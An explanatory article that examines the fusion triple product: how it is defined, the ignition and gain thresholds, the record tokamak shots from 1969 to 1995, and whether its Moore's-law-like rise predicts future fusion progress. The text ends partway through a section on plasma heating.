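# Does the rise of the fusion triple product from 1970 to 2000 predict future fusion progress?

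## What is the fusion triple product, and how high must it be?

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. It powers the Sun, and since the 1940s physicists have tried to build a machine that could use it to generate electricity. The fuel in such a machine must be roughly ten times hotter than the centre of the Sun. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. The fusion triple product is the usual measure of how close an experiment has come to getting more energy out of a plasma than was put into it. It is the plasma's density n (fuel nuclei per cubic metre) multiplied by its temperature T and its energy confinement time τ.

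The highest triple product reached by magnetic machines rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, a pace often compared with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. No magnetic machine beat the 1995 record for the next three decades. Whether the rise can help predict when commercial fusion will arrive depends first on what the triple product measures.

Fusion physicists give temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV); 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. The energy confinement time is the plasma's stored heat divided by the rate at which it loses heat, so it measures how well the plasma is insulated, not how long the plasma lasts. A plasma can run for minutes with a confinement time under a second, just as a draughty house can stay warm all winter if the boiler keeps running. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, which collects the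 published results of experiments since the 1950s, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) warn that advocates of a fusion concept sometimes use the pulse length in place of the confinement time, which inflates the triple product.

### Why the fuel must be hot

All nuclei carry positive charge, so they repel each other, and the repulsion grows as they approach. The nuclear force overcomes this repulsion and pulls them together only when they are about the width of a nucleus apart. Nuclei must move fast to get that close, and in a gas they move faster at higher temperatures. Firing a beam of fast nuclei at a cold target also produces some fusion, but the nuclei usually slow down too much before they can fuse. In a hot plasma, nuclei that don't fuse in one collision stay hot and may fuse in a later one.

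The easiest fusion fuel to ignite is a mixture of deuterium and tritium (D-T), the two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each D-T reaction produces a helium nucleus (an alpha particle) with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. D-T reacts faster than any other known fusion fuel, and its rate peaks at a lower temperature. The nuclear physicist Edward Teller recalled that by 1946 a group at Los Alamos understood that deuterium alone would need a temperature of about 35 keV, while a mixture with tritium would need only a few keV. Hendry and Lawson (1993) quote this recollection in *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* and doubt that anyone saw the details so clearly at the time, but D-T does need the lower temperature. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that ignition requires a triple product about 18 times higher with deuterium and helium-3 than with D-T. With deuterium alone, it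 must be nearly 40 times higher, even when the plasma also burns the products of its first reactions.

### How to hold a plasma

No solid wall can hold a plasma at 100 million degrees or more, because contact would cool and contaminate the plasma. Magnetic confinement instead uses magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma for seconds or longer. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and cross them only slowly, so a field can keep them off the wall. In a straight tube they would still escape at the ends. Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends, but, as Teller's account also describes, particles in a simple ring drift sideways across the field and reach the wall anyway. Twisting the field lines into a helix largely cancels the drift.

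Tokamaks and stellarators are ring-shaped machines that confine plasma with a twisted magnetic field. A tokamak creates the twist by driving a current through the plasma, whereas a stellarator creates it with the shape of its external coils and so needs no large current in the plasma.

Inertial confinement needs no lasting container because it compresses a fuel pellet, usually with lasers, so fast that the fuel fuses before it flies apart. The lecture notes *Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* contrast the long confinement at moderate density used with magnets with the short confinement at very high density used with pellets. In its best D-T shot of 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, held about 3 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre, around a millionth of the number of molecules in the same volume of air, with a confinement time of half a second. In 2021 the National Ignition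 Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, compressed its fuel to about 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre for less than a ten-billionth of a second.

### The ignition condition

A plasma is ignited when heat from fusion exceeds all losses, so that it stays hot without external heating. We can derive the condition this sets on n, T and τ in four steps, for a plasma of half deuterium and half tritium with n nuclei and n electrons per cubic metre, all at temperature T.

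1. Each particle carries an average energy of 3/2 T. Nuclei and electrons together therefore store 3nT of heat per cubic metre.
2. By the definition of the confinement time, the plasma loses heat at the rate 3nT/τ.
3. There are n/2 deuterium nuclei and n/2 tritium nuclei per cubic metre, so they react n²R/4 times per second, where R is the reaction rate per pair of nuclei. R depends steeply on temperature. (Physicists call it the reactivity and write it ⟨σv⟩.)
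4. Only the alpha particle heats the plasma. It is charged, so the magnetic field traps it, while the neutron flies straight out. The heat kept is n²R/4 times the alpha particle's energy, Eα.

At ignition the heat kept equals the heat lost:

n²R Eα / 4 = 3nT / τ

Dividing by n and rearranging gives nτ = 12T / (R Eα). Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product:

**n T τ = 12 T² / (R Eα)**

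At 15 keV, R is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, and Eα is 3,500 keV. The top of the fraction is 12 × 15² = 2,700 and the bottom is about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the result is a little under 3 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre.

The condition on nτ was already complete, but multiplying it by T is useful because density times temperature is proportional to the plasma's pressure, which is the limiting quantity in a magnetic machine. The University of Texas textbook section *Lawson Criterion* explains that operators can vary density and temperature separately over a wide range, but the stability of the plasma caps their product. The best temperature is therefore the one that requires the least pressure for a given confinement time, which is about 14 keV for D-T fuel. If density were the limiting quantity, the best temperature would be about 26 keV.

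### Adding radiation and a finite gain

The simple formula leaves out two things. Hot electrons give off X-rays whenever nuclei deflect them, a loss called bremsstrahlung, and most experiments run with external heating, well short of ignition. Wurzel and Hsu's fuller formula covers both:

**n T τ = 3 T² / [ (f + 1/Q) R E / 4 − C √T ]**

Here f is the share of fusion energy that stays in the plasma (0.2 for D-T), E is the total energy released per reaction (17,600 keV), Q is the ratio of fusion power to heating power, and C √T is the bremsstrahlung term. At ignition the heating power is zero, so 1/Q is zero, and without the radiation term the formula reduces to the simple one. Radiation raises the ignition threshold by only 5 or 6 per cent at 15 keV, but it dominates at low temperature. Below 4.3 keV, a D-T plasma radiates more power than its alpha particles supply, so it cannot ignite, however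 good the confinement, unless something traps the X-rays.

With standard values for the reaction rate, the formula gives the following triple products for a uniform, pure plasma, in units of 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre:

| Temperature | Q = 1 | Q = 10 | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 keV | 1.2 | 7.1 | 17 |
| 10 keV | 0.51 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 15 keV | 0.47 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 keV | 0.53 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 30 keV | 0.77 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
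| 40 keV | 1.1 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

The thresholds barely change between 10 and 20 keV, because they depend on the ratio of T² to the reaction rate, and the two grow about equally fast there. Outside this range, the thresholds rise. At the best temperatures, ignition requires only about six times the triple product needed for Q = 1, a small factor compared with the 40,000-fold rise in the triple product. It requires less than twice the triple product needed for Q = 10. These gaps are small because alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at Q = 5 they already heat the plasma as much as the external heaters do. Beyond that, each improvement in confinement lets alpha heating replace more of the external heating.

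### Which gain?

Scientific gain (Q) is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel or its target. Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. The formula above uses a different ratio, which counts only the heating energy that the fuel absorbs. In a magnetic machine the fuel absorbs about 90 per cent, so the two ratios are nearly equal. In NIF's method, the laser heats a metal case, and X-rays from the case compress the pellet. Only about 1 per cent of the laser energy reaches the fuel, so the ratio in the formula is about 100 times Q.

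Engineering gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it uses to run itself. Unlike the previous two ratios, it counts the electricity that runs the heaters or lasers. A plant that sells electricity needs an engineering gain well above 1.

In laser fusion, "ignition" also means Q above 1, a definition that the US National Academies adopted in 1997 because specialists could not agree on another. A tokamak at Q = 1 is far from ignition in the first sense.

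### What Lawson asked for

The analysis comes from John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, the British atomic research establishment. His colleagues were optimistic about fusion, and he wanted to work out for himself how hard it would be, according to *Lawson's magic formula*, an article from ITER, the organisation building the world's largest tokamak, in France. He wrote a secret report in 1955 and published the analysis in 1957.

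Lawson treated two idealised cases. In the first, the plasma traps its charged fusion products and sustains itself, which sets the minimum temperature for ignition. In the second, an outside source heats the plasma instantly and keeps it hot for a set time, while all the fusion products escape. The gain of such a pulse depends on the temperature and on the product of density and time. Lawson states in the abstract of the 1957 paper that the temperature must be high enough and that the reaction must last long enough to burn a definite fraction of the fuel.

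He set a gain of 2 as the target for a useful reactor, well short of ignition. The figure follows from the efficiency of power stations. The heat that comes out of a plant is the fusion energy plus the heating energy that went in, so a gain of 2 gives three units of heat for each unit supplied. If the plant turns a third of that heat into electricity, it produces just enough to supply the next pulse, with none left to sell.

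Lawson specified a temperature and, separately, a product of density and confinement time. The triple product, which combines all three, came later, but *Lawson criteria*, a glossary entry from the European research consortium EUROfusion, says that Lawson specified a minimum for it. For this reason, Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, an update to their survey, recommend the plural "criteria" and ask writers to say whether they mean the criteria for ignition or for a stated gain.

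### Thresholds for a real tokamak

The table assumes a plasma that is equally hot and dense throughout. Real plasmas are hottest and densest in the middle, and experimenters usually report the values there. If density and temperature both fall towards the edge along a parabola, the average pressure is a third of the central pressure, and most of the fusion happens in a small core. Real plasmas also contain impurities, such as atoms knocked off the wall and helium left over from fusion. These add to the radiation and take up pressure that fuel could have used.

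Both effects raise the central value that a machine must reach. For a modern tokamak, Wurzel and Hsu put the threshold for Q = 1 near 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre, about twice the figure for a uniform plasma, assuming a central temperature of 20 keV or somewhat more. *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel, 2019) gives a central value of about 5 × 10²¹ or more for a D-T tokamak power plant. Both figures are rounded, and the exact threshold depends on the machine and the purity of its plasma.

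Teams also calculated the confinement time differently, which affects comparisons between machines. While a plasma is warming up, part of the heating power goes into raising its temperature. The teams at JET and at the Japanese tokamak JT-60 subtracted this part before calculating the confinement time, but the team at the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in Princeton did not. For the same plasma, subtracting this part gives a longer confinement time and a higher triple product. Wurzel and Hsu convert every result to TFTR's method, so their values for JET and JT-60 can be lower than those the laboratories announced.

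### Why the triple product does not fix the gain

The gain, Q, depends separately on the temperature and on the product nτ. An experimenter can double the density, halve the confinement time and keep the same gain. Temperature can't be exchanged for density or confinement time in this way, because the reaction rate depends on it so steeply. Popular accounts, and some expert ones, wrongly treat Q as a function of the triple product alone. Wurzel's article opens with the claim that "a single value tells us how close a fusion experiment is to net power", although it later explains that the temperature matters as well.

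According to the formula above, a uniform plasma with a triple product of 2 × 10²¹ has a gain of about 11 at 15 keV, but only about 2 at 5 keV or 40 keV.

The point has caused confusion since at least 1984, when Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* correctly reported that a small, dense tokamak had passed the minimum product of density and confinement time, 6 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre. But the tokamak's plasma was at 1.5 keV, a tenth of the temperature desirable in a reactor, and its triple product was roughly an eighth of the value a tokamak needs for Q = 1.

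A more recent case is MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. MagLIF sends a huge pulse of current through a small metal cylinder, which crushes it onto preheated, magnetised fuel inside. One shot in 2018 reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, which puts it at the Q = 1 line for magnetic machines on a chart of triple products by date. But that line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, and the shot reached only 2.6 keV. At that temperature, D-T nuclei react more than 250 times more slowly than at 15 keV, and the fuel loses more energy to radiation than it gains from alpha heating. The shot also used pure deuterium, which reacts more slowly still. The line therefore doesn't show how close this shot came to Q = 1. Wurzel and Hsu make the same correction, and advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

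The measure can also mislead at the hot end, and here the case is more awkward, because it concerns the record itself. The highest triple product of any tokamak belongs to TFTR, and the highest gain to JET:

| | TFTR, record triple product | JET, record gain |
|---|---|---|
| Central ion temperature | 43 keV | 28 keV |
| Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Heating power | 17 MW | 26 MW |
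| Fusion power | 2.8 MW | 16 MW |
| Scientific gain | 0.16 | 0.63 |

JET's triple product was 40 per cent lower, but its gain was four times higher. Temperature explains part of this difference. At 43 keV, the nuclei are well above the temperature where further heating adds enough reactions to be worthwhile, and a plasma there needs a much larger triple product for the same gain. The formula for a uniform plasma gives both shots a gain of roughly 0.6.

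That eliminates TFTR's lead but leaves most of the gap unexplained. Another TFTR shot, at almost the same temperature, reached a gain of 0.28 with a triple product of only 5.3 × 10²⁰. So temperature was not the only factor, and there were probably several others. A measurement at the plasma's center does not show how much of the plasma is that hot and dense. The formula assumes that ions and electrons are equally hot, but TFTR's ions were at 43 keV and its electrons at 12 keV. Both machines also heated their plasma with beams of fast atoms, which cause fusion reactions that a formula for a thermal plasma omits. The tabulated values do not show which of these factors mattered most.

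In laser fusion, the triple product is no longer a useful measure once the fuel ignites, because a burning pellet flies apart sooner and its triple product falls as its gain rises. For magnetic machines past breakeven, Wurzel and Hsu expect a higher triple product to mean a higher gain if the temperature is between about 10 and 30 keV. The temperature in TFTR's record shot, the highest point on the tokamak curve, was above that range.

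## How fast did the triple product rise between 1970 and 2000?

Between 1969 and 1995 the record triple product of magnetic machines doubled every 1.7 years on average, close to the 1.8 years that popular accounts often quote. The pace was very uneven. The record doubled in less than a year until 1978, and about every three years after that. It did not rise after February 1995 for the rest of the century.

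### The record shots

Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update lists several dozen tokamak results, nine of which set a record for magnetic machines between 1969 and 1995. The last column below is the product of the three before it.

| Year | Machine | Density (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | Temperature (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Moscow | 2.25 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
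| 1971 | ST, Princeton | 4 | 0.5 | 0.0034 | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1972 | ST, Princeton | 6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 7.1 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1976 | PLT, Princeton | 5.2 | 1.54 | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A, MIT | 150 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, MIT | 150 | 1.5 | 0.052 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| November 1991 | JET, England | 4.1 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
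| February 1995 | TFTR, Princeton | 6.6 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

All nine are tokamaks. The best American stellarator of 1969, Princeton's Model C, reached 1.0 × 10¹⁴, about 1/200 of T-3's value. Princeton's physicists converted Model C into the ST tokamak within six months (Meade, *50 Years of Fusion Research*, 2009).

### The doubling times

The record triple product doubled about every 1.7 years on average between T-3 and TFTR. It rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ to 7.9 × 10²⁰, a factor of 39,500, or 15.3 doublings (log₂ 39,500). Most of the records have a year but no exact date. If each of those was set in the middle of its year, the 15.3 doublings took 25.6 years.

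A straight line fitted by least squares to the logarithms of all nine records also gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Over exactly 1970 to 2000, the doubling time is longer, at 2.0 years, because T-3 still held the record at the start of 1970 and no new record was set in the last five years.

The same calculation for shorter periods gives very different results:

| Period | Rise | Years | Doublings | Doubling time (years) |
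|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 (T-3 to Alcator A) | 1,200-fold | 9.0 | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| 1978–1984 (Alcator A to Alcator C) | 5-fold | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1984–1991 (Alcator C to JET) | 5-fold | 7.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 1991–1995 (JET to TFTR) | 1.3-fold | 3.3 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 1969–1995 (T-3 to TFTR) | 39,500-fold | 25.6 | 15.3 | 1.7 |

The average doubling time of 1.7 years is correct, but the record rarely grew at that rate. Two-thirds of the doublings came in the first nine years. Steady growth at the average rate would have put the 1978 record at about 8 × 10¹⁷. Alcator A's value that year was 29 times higher, and TFR had already passed 8 × 10¹⁷ four years earlier. The records at both ends lie below the fitted line and those in the middle lie above it, as happens with a straight line fitted to a curve that flattens.

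### How much can nine points show?

There are only nine data points, and some of them are weak. The last interval, from 1991 to 1995, is the least reliable because JET's and TFTR's records differ by only 30 per cent. If each figure were wrong by 10 per cent, in opposite directions, the doubling time for that interval could be anything from 5 to 40 years, so the two points show only that growth was slow.

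The two Alcators also strongly affect the doubling times. They were small machines with cool plasmas more than twenty times denser than any other in the table, and a critic could argue that they were outside the main line of development. Without them, the doubling time is 1.0 year up to PLT in 1976 and 2.0 years from PLT to JET, so growth still slows, but less abruptly. The Alcator figures are also somewhat uncertain. Meade gives Alcator A a product of density and confinement time of about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, half of Wurzel and Hsu's value. With Meade's figure, the doubling time is 1.0 year before 1978 and 1.8 years from 1978 to 1984.

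A third weakness is the seven-year gap before JET's record, which is partly due to missing entries in the list. According to Meade, the large tokamaks had reached about 20 keV by the mid-1980s, after four years of operation, with a product of electron density and confinement time of about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. If a single shot achieved both, its triple product was up to 3 × 10²⁰, more than twice Alcator C's record. Wurzel and Hsu list no such shot. If it took place in 1986, the doubling time was about 1.5 years from 1984 to 1986 and about 6 years from 1986 to 1995.

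Growth slows well before 2000 in every version of the data, but the date of the slowdown depends on which results are included. It comes around 1978 with the Alcators, and in the mid-1980s without them but with Meade's beam-heated plasmas. The individual doubling times after 1978 are too uncertain to support finer distinctions, such as whether growth was slower in 1984–1991 than in 1978–1984.

Beyond these nine points, Wurzel and Hsu found in their original survey that fusion concepts generally advance rapidly early in their development and slow down as they approach the values needed for Q = 1. The tokamak curve fits that pattern.

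### The choices behind the numbers

Several choices affect each triple product, and they matter most when they differ between the early and late records.

Wurzel and Hsu use central values of density and temperature. Where a tokamak team published only averages, they multiply the temperature by 2 and the density by 1.5, so a central triple product is typically three times the average one. If every point follows the same rule, this shifts the whole curve up without changing its slope. A chart that used an average value for 1969 and a central one for 1995 would overstate the growth, giving an apparent overall doubling time of 1.5 years.

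**Ion and electron density.** Only the ions fuse, but electron density is easier to measure. For the seven records up to 1984, Wurzel and Hsu had only the electron density and assumed that the ion density was the same. For JET and TFTR they had both, and the ion density was about 20 per cent lower because each impurity atom supplies several electrons and no fuel. Assuming equal densities therefore makes the early records slightly too high. Using electron density throughout would raise TFTR's triple product to 1.0 × 10²¹ and shorten the overall doubling time from 1.7 years to 1.6.

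Temperature makes a bigger difference at the start of the curve. T-3 became famous for an electron temperature of 1 keV, but Wurzel notes that its ions were at only 0.3 keV. A chart that used the electron temperature for T-3 would start 3.5 times higher and show an overall doubling time of 1.9 years. T-3's figure is also uncertain because, for experiments before 1970, it is often unclear whether the published density, temperature and confinement time occurred at the same moment. However, doubling or halving T-3's value would change the overall doubling time only to 1.8 or 1.6 years, respectively.

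Most of these experiments ran without tritium, which is radioactive and hard to handle. JET's record shot in 1991 used deuterium, a week before the machine's first shots with tritium. The choice of fuel doesn't affect the triple product, because density, temperature and confinement time can be measured in any fuel, but it does affect the gain. Deuterium alone produces very little fusion power, so teams calculated the gain the same plasma would have had with a deuterium-tritium (D-T) mixture. Some histories say that tokamaks reached breakeven in the 1990s because of these calculated figures, called equivalent gains. *JT-60U Achieved Optimized Negative Magnetic Shear Discharges with QDT > 1* (1996), published by the Japanese research institute QST, reports an equivalent gain of 1.05 for the Japanese tokamak JT-60U, and QST's *JT-60U Reaches 1.25 of Equivalent Fusion Power Gain* (1998) reports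 1.25. No tokamak has exceeded a gain of 0.63 with real D-T fuel.

Wurzel and Hsu calculate confinement time by TFTR's method, which does not subtract the power still warming the plasma from the heating power, so that Q = 1 means the same for every machine. They mark the results they converted to this method. JET's 1991 record is unmarked, so its published confinement time may already have followed TFTR's method. If it didn't, JET's value should be lower, and the triple product grew faster from 1991 to 1995 than the table shows.

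### Did JT-60U hold the record?

The last of these choices determines which machine holds the record. QST's *World Highest Fusion Triple Product Marked in High-βp H-mode Plasmas* (August 1996) announced that JT-60U had reached a triple product of 1.5 × 10²¹ at an ion temperature of 45 keV, nearly twice TFTR's value and about 20 per cent above JT-60U's previous best, from 1994. Meade's history also credits JT-60U with the record.

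Wurzel and Hsu list a 1996 JT-60U shot with the same temperature, almost certainly the same shot, but give it a triple product of only 5.1 × 10²⁰. The whole difference appears to come from the confinement time. With their density and temperature, the Japanese figure requires about 0.77 seconds, but they list 0.26 seconds. The ratio implies that about two-thirds of the heating power was still warming the plasma at the time of the measurement.

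Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The longer time describes how slowly the plasma was losing heat at that moment, and a plasma that kept the same insulation in a steady state would need much less heating. The shorter time is the stored heat divided by all the power the machine was delivering. It is the better measure of how close a shot came to breakeven, because the heaters had to supply that power regardless of what it did in the plasma.

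Substituting the Japanese figure barely changes the long-term average. From T-3 to JT-60U in August 1996, the triple product doubled 16.2 times in 27.1 years, which is still once every 1.7 years. The substitution does make growth in the 1990s look less slow. The doubling time from JET's 1991 record to JT-60U's 1996 result is 3.7 years, compared with 9 years from JET's record to TFTR's, though JET's and JT-60U's confinement times may have been calculated differently. From 1978 to 1996 the doubling time is 3.0 years, compared with 3.3 using TFTR's figure. The slowdown after 1978 therefore appears with either method, and only the near-standstill of the early 1990s depends on how Wurzel and Hsu treat warming plasmas.

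### The 1.8-year figure and its rivals

An anonymous plasma physicist reviewed the book *The Future of Fusion Energy* in a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022). The reviewer writes that the triple product doubled every 1.8 years, faster than Moore's law, and rose by five orders of magnitude in total since 1970. These figures are consistent, since a 100,000-fold rise in 30 years is a doubling every 1.8 years. Wurzel and Hsu's data show a smaller rise over a shorter time, at nearly the same rate. The reviewer also points out that the data stop in 2000 and that the trend did not continue.

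Other writers give different totals. Lister and Weisen (2005), in *What will we learn from ITER?*, put the rise at six orders of magnitude in the thirty years between the first tokamak experiments and JET's D-T experiments of the 1990s, which implies a doubling time of 1.5 years. Meade gives a factor of about 10 million since 1958. ITER's web page *Fusion Energy* says that "key fusion plasma performance parameters" rose 10,000-fold over 60 years, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 years, but doesn't specify the parameters.

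Much of this disagreement comes from the starting point. Wurzel and Hsu's list includes ZETA, a British machine from 1957 that squeezed its plasma with an electric current and reached a triple product of 9 × 10¹⁴. From ZETA to TFTR the record rose about 900,000-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. That increase is close to Lister and Weisen's factor of a million, although they count from a later date. It is about a tenth of Meade's figure.

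Including ZETA also changes the shape of the curve. The best triple product rose only 22-fold in the twelve years from ZETA to T-3, doubling every 2.7 years. Growth was fastest in the nine years after T-3 and slower before and after that period, so a trend measured from 1969 starts at the beginning of the fastest growth in the field's history.

### Faster than Moore's law?

A popular chart shows the triple product rising alongside the number of transistors on a chip. Lister and Weisen, two physicists at a Swiss plasma research centre, published a version in 2005 that also included the energy of particle accelerators. Their article defended the cost of ITER, then about €500 million a year for ten years of construction, and they used the chart as evidence that tokamak research had kept pace with two famously successful fields. They call its timescale "somewhat arbitrary" because they plotted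 accelerator experiments by the year they were planned and tokamak experiments by the year they were performed.

Against a Moore's law doubling of two years, the claim is true for the whole period and false for most of it. Between 1969 and 1995 Moore's law would give a 7,000-fold rise, and the triple product rose 39,500-fold. But nearly all of that lead dates from before Alcator A:

| Period | Triple product | Doubling every two years |
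|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | 1,200-fold | 23-fold |
| 1978–1995 | 33-fold | 320-fold |

In the later period, which includes all the large tokamaks, fusion gained about a tenth as much as Moore's law would have given.

Brian Potter objects to the comparison itself, in IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He considers the chart misleading because chips already worked when Moore's law began, and fusion reactors still don't. A machine that barely works is no more useful when it becomes twice as good. New technologies often have to improve thousands or millions of times before anyone can use them, and Potter argues that successful ones usually do so quickly. He gives three examples, shown here with the doubling times they imply:

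| Technology | Start | End | Rise | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of a light bulb | 14.5 hours (1879) | nearly 1,400 hours (1880) | about 100-fold | 8 weeks |
| Range of radio | 30 feet (1894) | 2,100 miles (1901) | 370,000-fold | 5 months |
| Power of a fission reactor | 0.5 watts (1942) | 10 million watts (1954) | 20 million-fold | 6 months |
| Triple product, nine years after T-3's record | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ (1969) | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ (1978) | 1,200-fold | 11 months |
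| Triple product, all records | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ (1969) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ (1995) | 39,500-fold | 20 months |

Potter concludes that, by this standard, fusion is more unusual for how long its backers kept funding it than for how fast it progressed. He thinks private investors would have given up in the 1950s, after experiments showed that plasma was much harder to confine than the first theorists had assumed.

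The objection to the chart is sound, because doubling every two years doesn't show that a technology is doing well if it doesn't yet work. The examples are less convincing as a measure of how fast fusion should have progressed. Potter chose three technologies that succeeded, and a list of early technologies that improved quickly and then failed might look much the same. Also, in the nine years after T-3's record, the triple product grew not much more slowly than fission power had, although Potter would start counting in the 1940s or 1950s, which makes fusion look slower.

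Another problem with the fission example is that the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, sustained a chain reaction from the day it started. Its operators deliberately held it at half a watt because it had no cooling system or radiation shield. The later rise in power therefore shows how quickly engineers scaled up a reaction that already worked, while the triple product measures progress toward a reaction that does not yet sustain itself. Lister and Weisen draw the same contrast, saying that the difficulty with fission is making the reaction go slowly enough, whereas fusion has no chain reaction that could run away.

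IFP also answers the objection. Marconi built a working radio in only a few years, but physicists had by then spent decades studying electricity. Fusion researchers had to develop the science of hot plasmas while building the machines. In the early 1950s the word "plasma" was so unfamiliar in physics that medical journals asked fusion physicists for papers, assuming they studied blood plasma. Potter therefore regards fusion as a mixture of technology and basic science, whose progress looks slow only by the standards of technology.

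The state of the theory gives this reply good support. According to Lister and Weisen, the standard theory of how heat and particles leak out of a tokamak considers only collisions between particles, and it underestimated most of the leakage by a factor of 10 to 100. Turbulence causes the rest, and in 2005 they still thought that a prediction from first principles was some way off. Tokamak builders raised the triple product 40,000-fold without a theory that could predict how well the next machine would confine its plasma.

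The reply explains the slow pace, but it also weakens the case for treating the curve as a law. If each doubling depended partly on discoveries about plasma, nothing guaranteed that those discoveries would continue at the same rate.

Fusion also differs from chips in how it earns money. A chip with twice as many transistors is a better product, so chipmakers could sell each generation and spend part of the income on developing the next. A tokamak below breakeven produces no electricity to sell, however close to breakeven it gets. *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, a Google DeepMind essay (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), argues that in most fields, progress like fusion's would have solved the main problems decades ago, but fusion's main product is available only "at the end of the line". The essay describes progress over the past 70 years of experiments as "fairly steady", which does not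 match the triple-product record.

Lister and Weisen acknowledge that tokamaks needed more money and staff as their performance improved, until countries had to pool their money to build a machine such as JET. Governments paid for the machines that set all nine records in the table, and no machine produced sales that could help fund its more expensive successor.

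## What made the triple product rise?

Most of the rise came from temperature and confinement time. Between T-3's record in 1969 and TFTR's in 1995, temperature rose 143-fold and confinement time 93-fold, but density only 3-fold. The three did not climb together, as the ratios between record shots in Wurzel and Hsu's data show:

| Step | Density | Temperature | Confinement time | Triple product |
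|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 (1969) to PLT (1976) | × 2.3 | × 5.1 | × 13 | × 160 |
| PLT to Alcator C (1984) | × 29 | × 1.0 | × 1.3 | × 37 |
| Alcator C to JET (1991) | ÷ 37 | × 12 | × 15 | × 5 |
| JET to TFTR (1995) | × 1.6 | × 2.3 | ÷ 2.9 | × 1.3 |

### The switch to tokamaks

In most machines of the 1960s, plasma leaked out at roughly the rate given by the physicist David Bohm's formula, in which losses speed up as the plasma gets hotter. If that formula held at fusion temperatures, no machine of practical size could work.

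In the summer of 1968, physicists from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow told a conference in Novosibirsk that their T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees, with a confinement time above 10 milliseconds. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, that was ten times better than any other machine. Many foreign physicists did not believe it because they suspected that a few stray fast particles had distorted the Soviet measurements, as had happened with Britain's ZETA machine in 1957.

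Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, invited the British to check. Five men from the Culham laboratory arrived in the spring of 1969 with 5 tonnes of equipment. They fired a laser through the plasma and collected the light that the electrons scattered. A moving electron shifts the light's wavelength, so hotter electrons produce a wider spread of wavelengths. A few stray particles hardly change the result. By early August the team had measured 88 shots. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published that November, reports electron temperatures of up to 1 keV, or about 12 million degrees.

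The claimed confinement time is less well supported, since Wurzel and Hsu list only 3 milliseconds for T-3's record shot. But Meade puts T-3's confinement time, in a hot plasma, at about 30 times what Bohm's formula predicted. T-3 had 30 times the confinement time, 4.5 times the density and 1.5 times the temperature of Princeton's Model C stellarator.

Princeton converted Model C at once, and by 1972 laboratories outside the Soviet Union were building 17 tokamaks, according to IFP.

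### Larger machines and denser plasmas

Nobody knew why tokamaks worked so well, but so many were running that physicists could compare them and fit formulas to the results. One early rule was that doubling a tokamak's radius might quadruple its confinement time. This would follow from simple diffusion, since the time heat takes to diffuse out grows with the square of the distance. A larger plasma current also helped, by strengthening the twist in the magnetic field.

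PLT, which started up at Princeton in 1975, was one of the largest machines of its time. Its plasma ring had a radius of 1.32 metres and was 0.8 metres thick, according to Fusion Energy Base's *PLT*. Its confinement time of 0.04 seconds was 13 times as long as T-3's.

The two Alcators at MIT were small and relied on strong magnetic fields instead. Alcator A's record shot used a field of 8.7 tesla, about two and a half times the field JET was later designed for. A strong field lets a small plasma carry a dense current without becoming unstable, and a plasma with a denser current can hold more fuel. In Alcator A the confinement time also seemed to grow in proportion to the density, so extra density raised the triple product both directly and by lengthening the confinement time.

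In Alcator C, confinement time stopped rising with density at high densities when the team fed in fuel as gas, which enters at the edge of the plasma. In 1983 the team instead fired frozen fuel pellets deep into the plasma, and confinement time rose with density again. Alcator C's record shot was no denser than Alcator A's, but it had 2.6 times the confinement time and nearly twice the temperature, partly because the machine was bigger.

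### Heating the plasma

The Alcators' plasmas were cool because only the plasma current heated them. A current heats a plasma as it heats a wire, but a plasma's electrical resistance falls steeply as it gets hotter. This method therefore becomes ineffective at a few keV, and reaching higher temperatures requires an outside source of heat.

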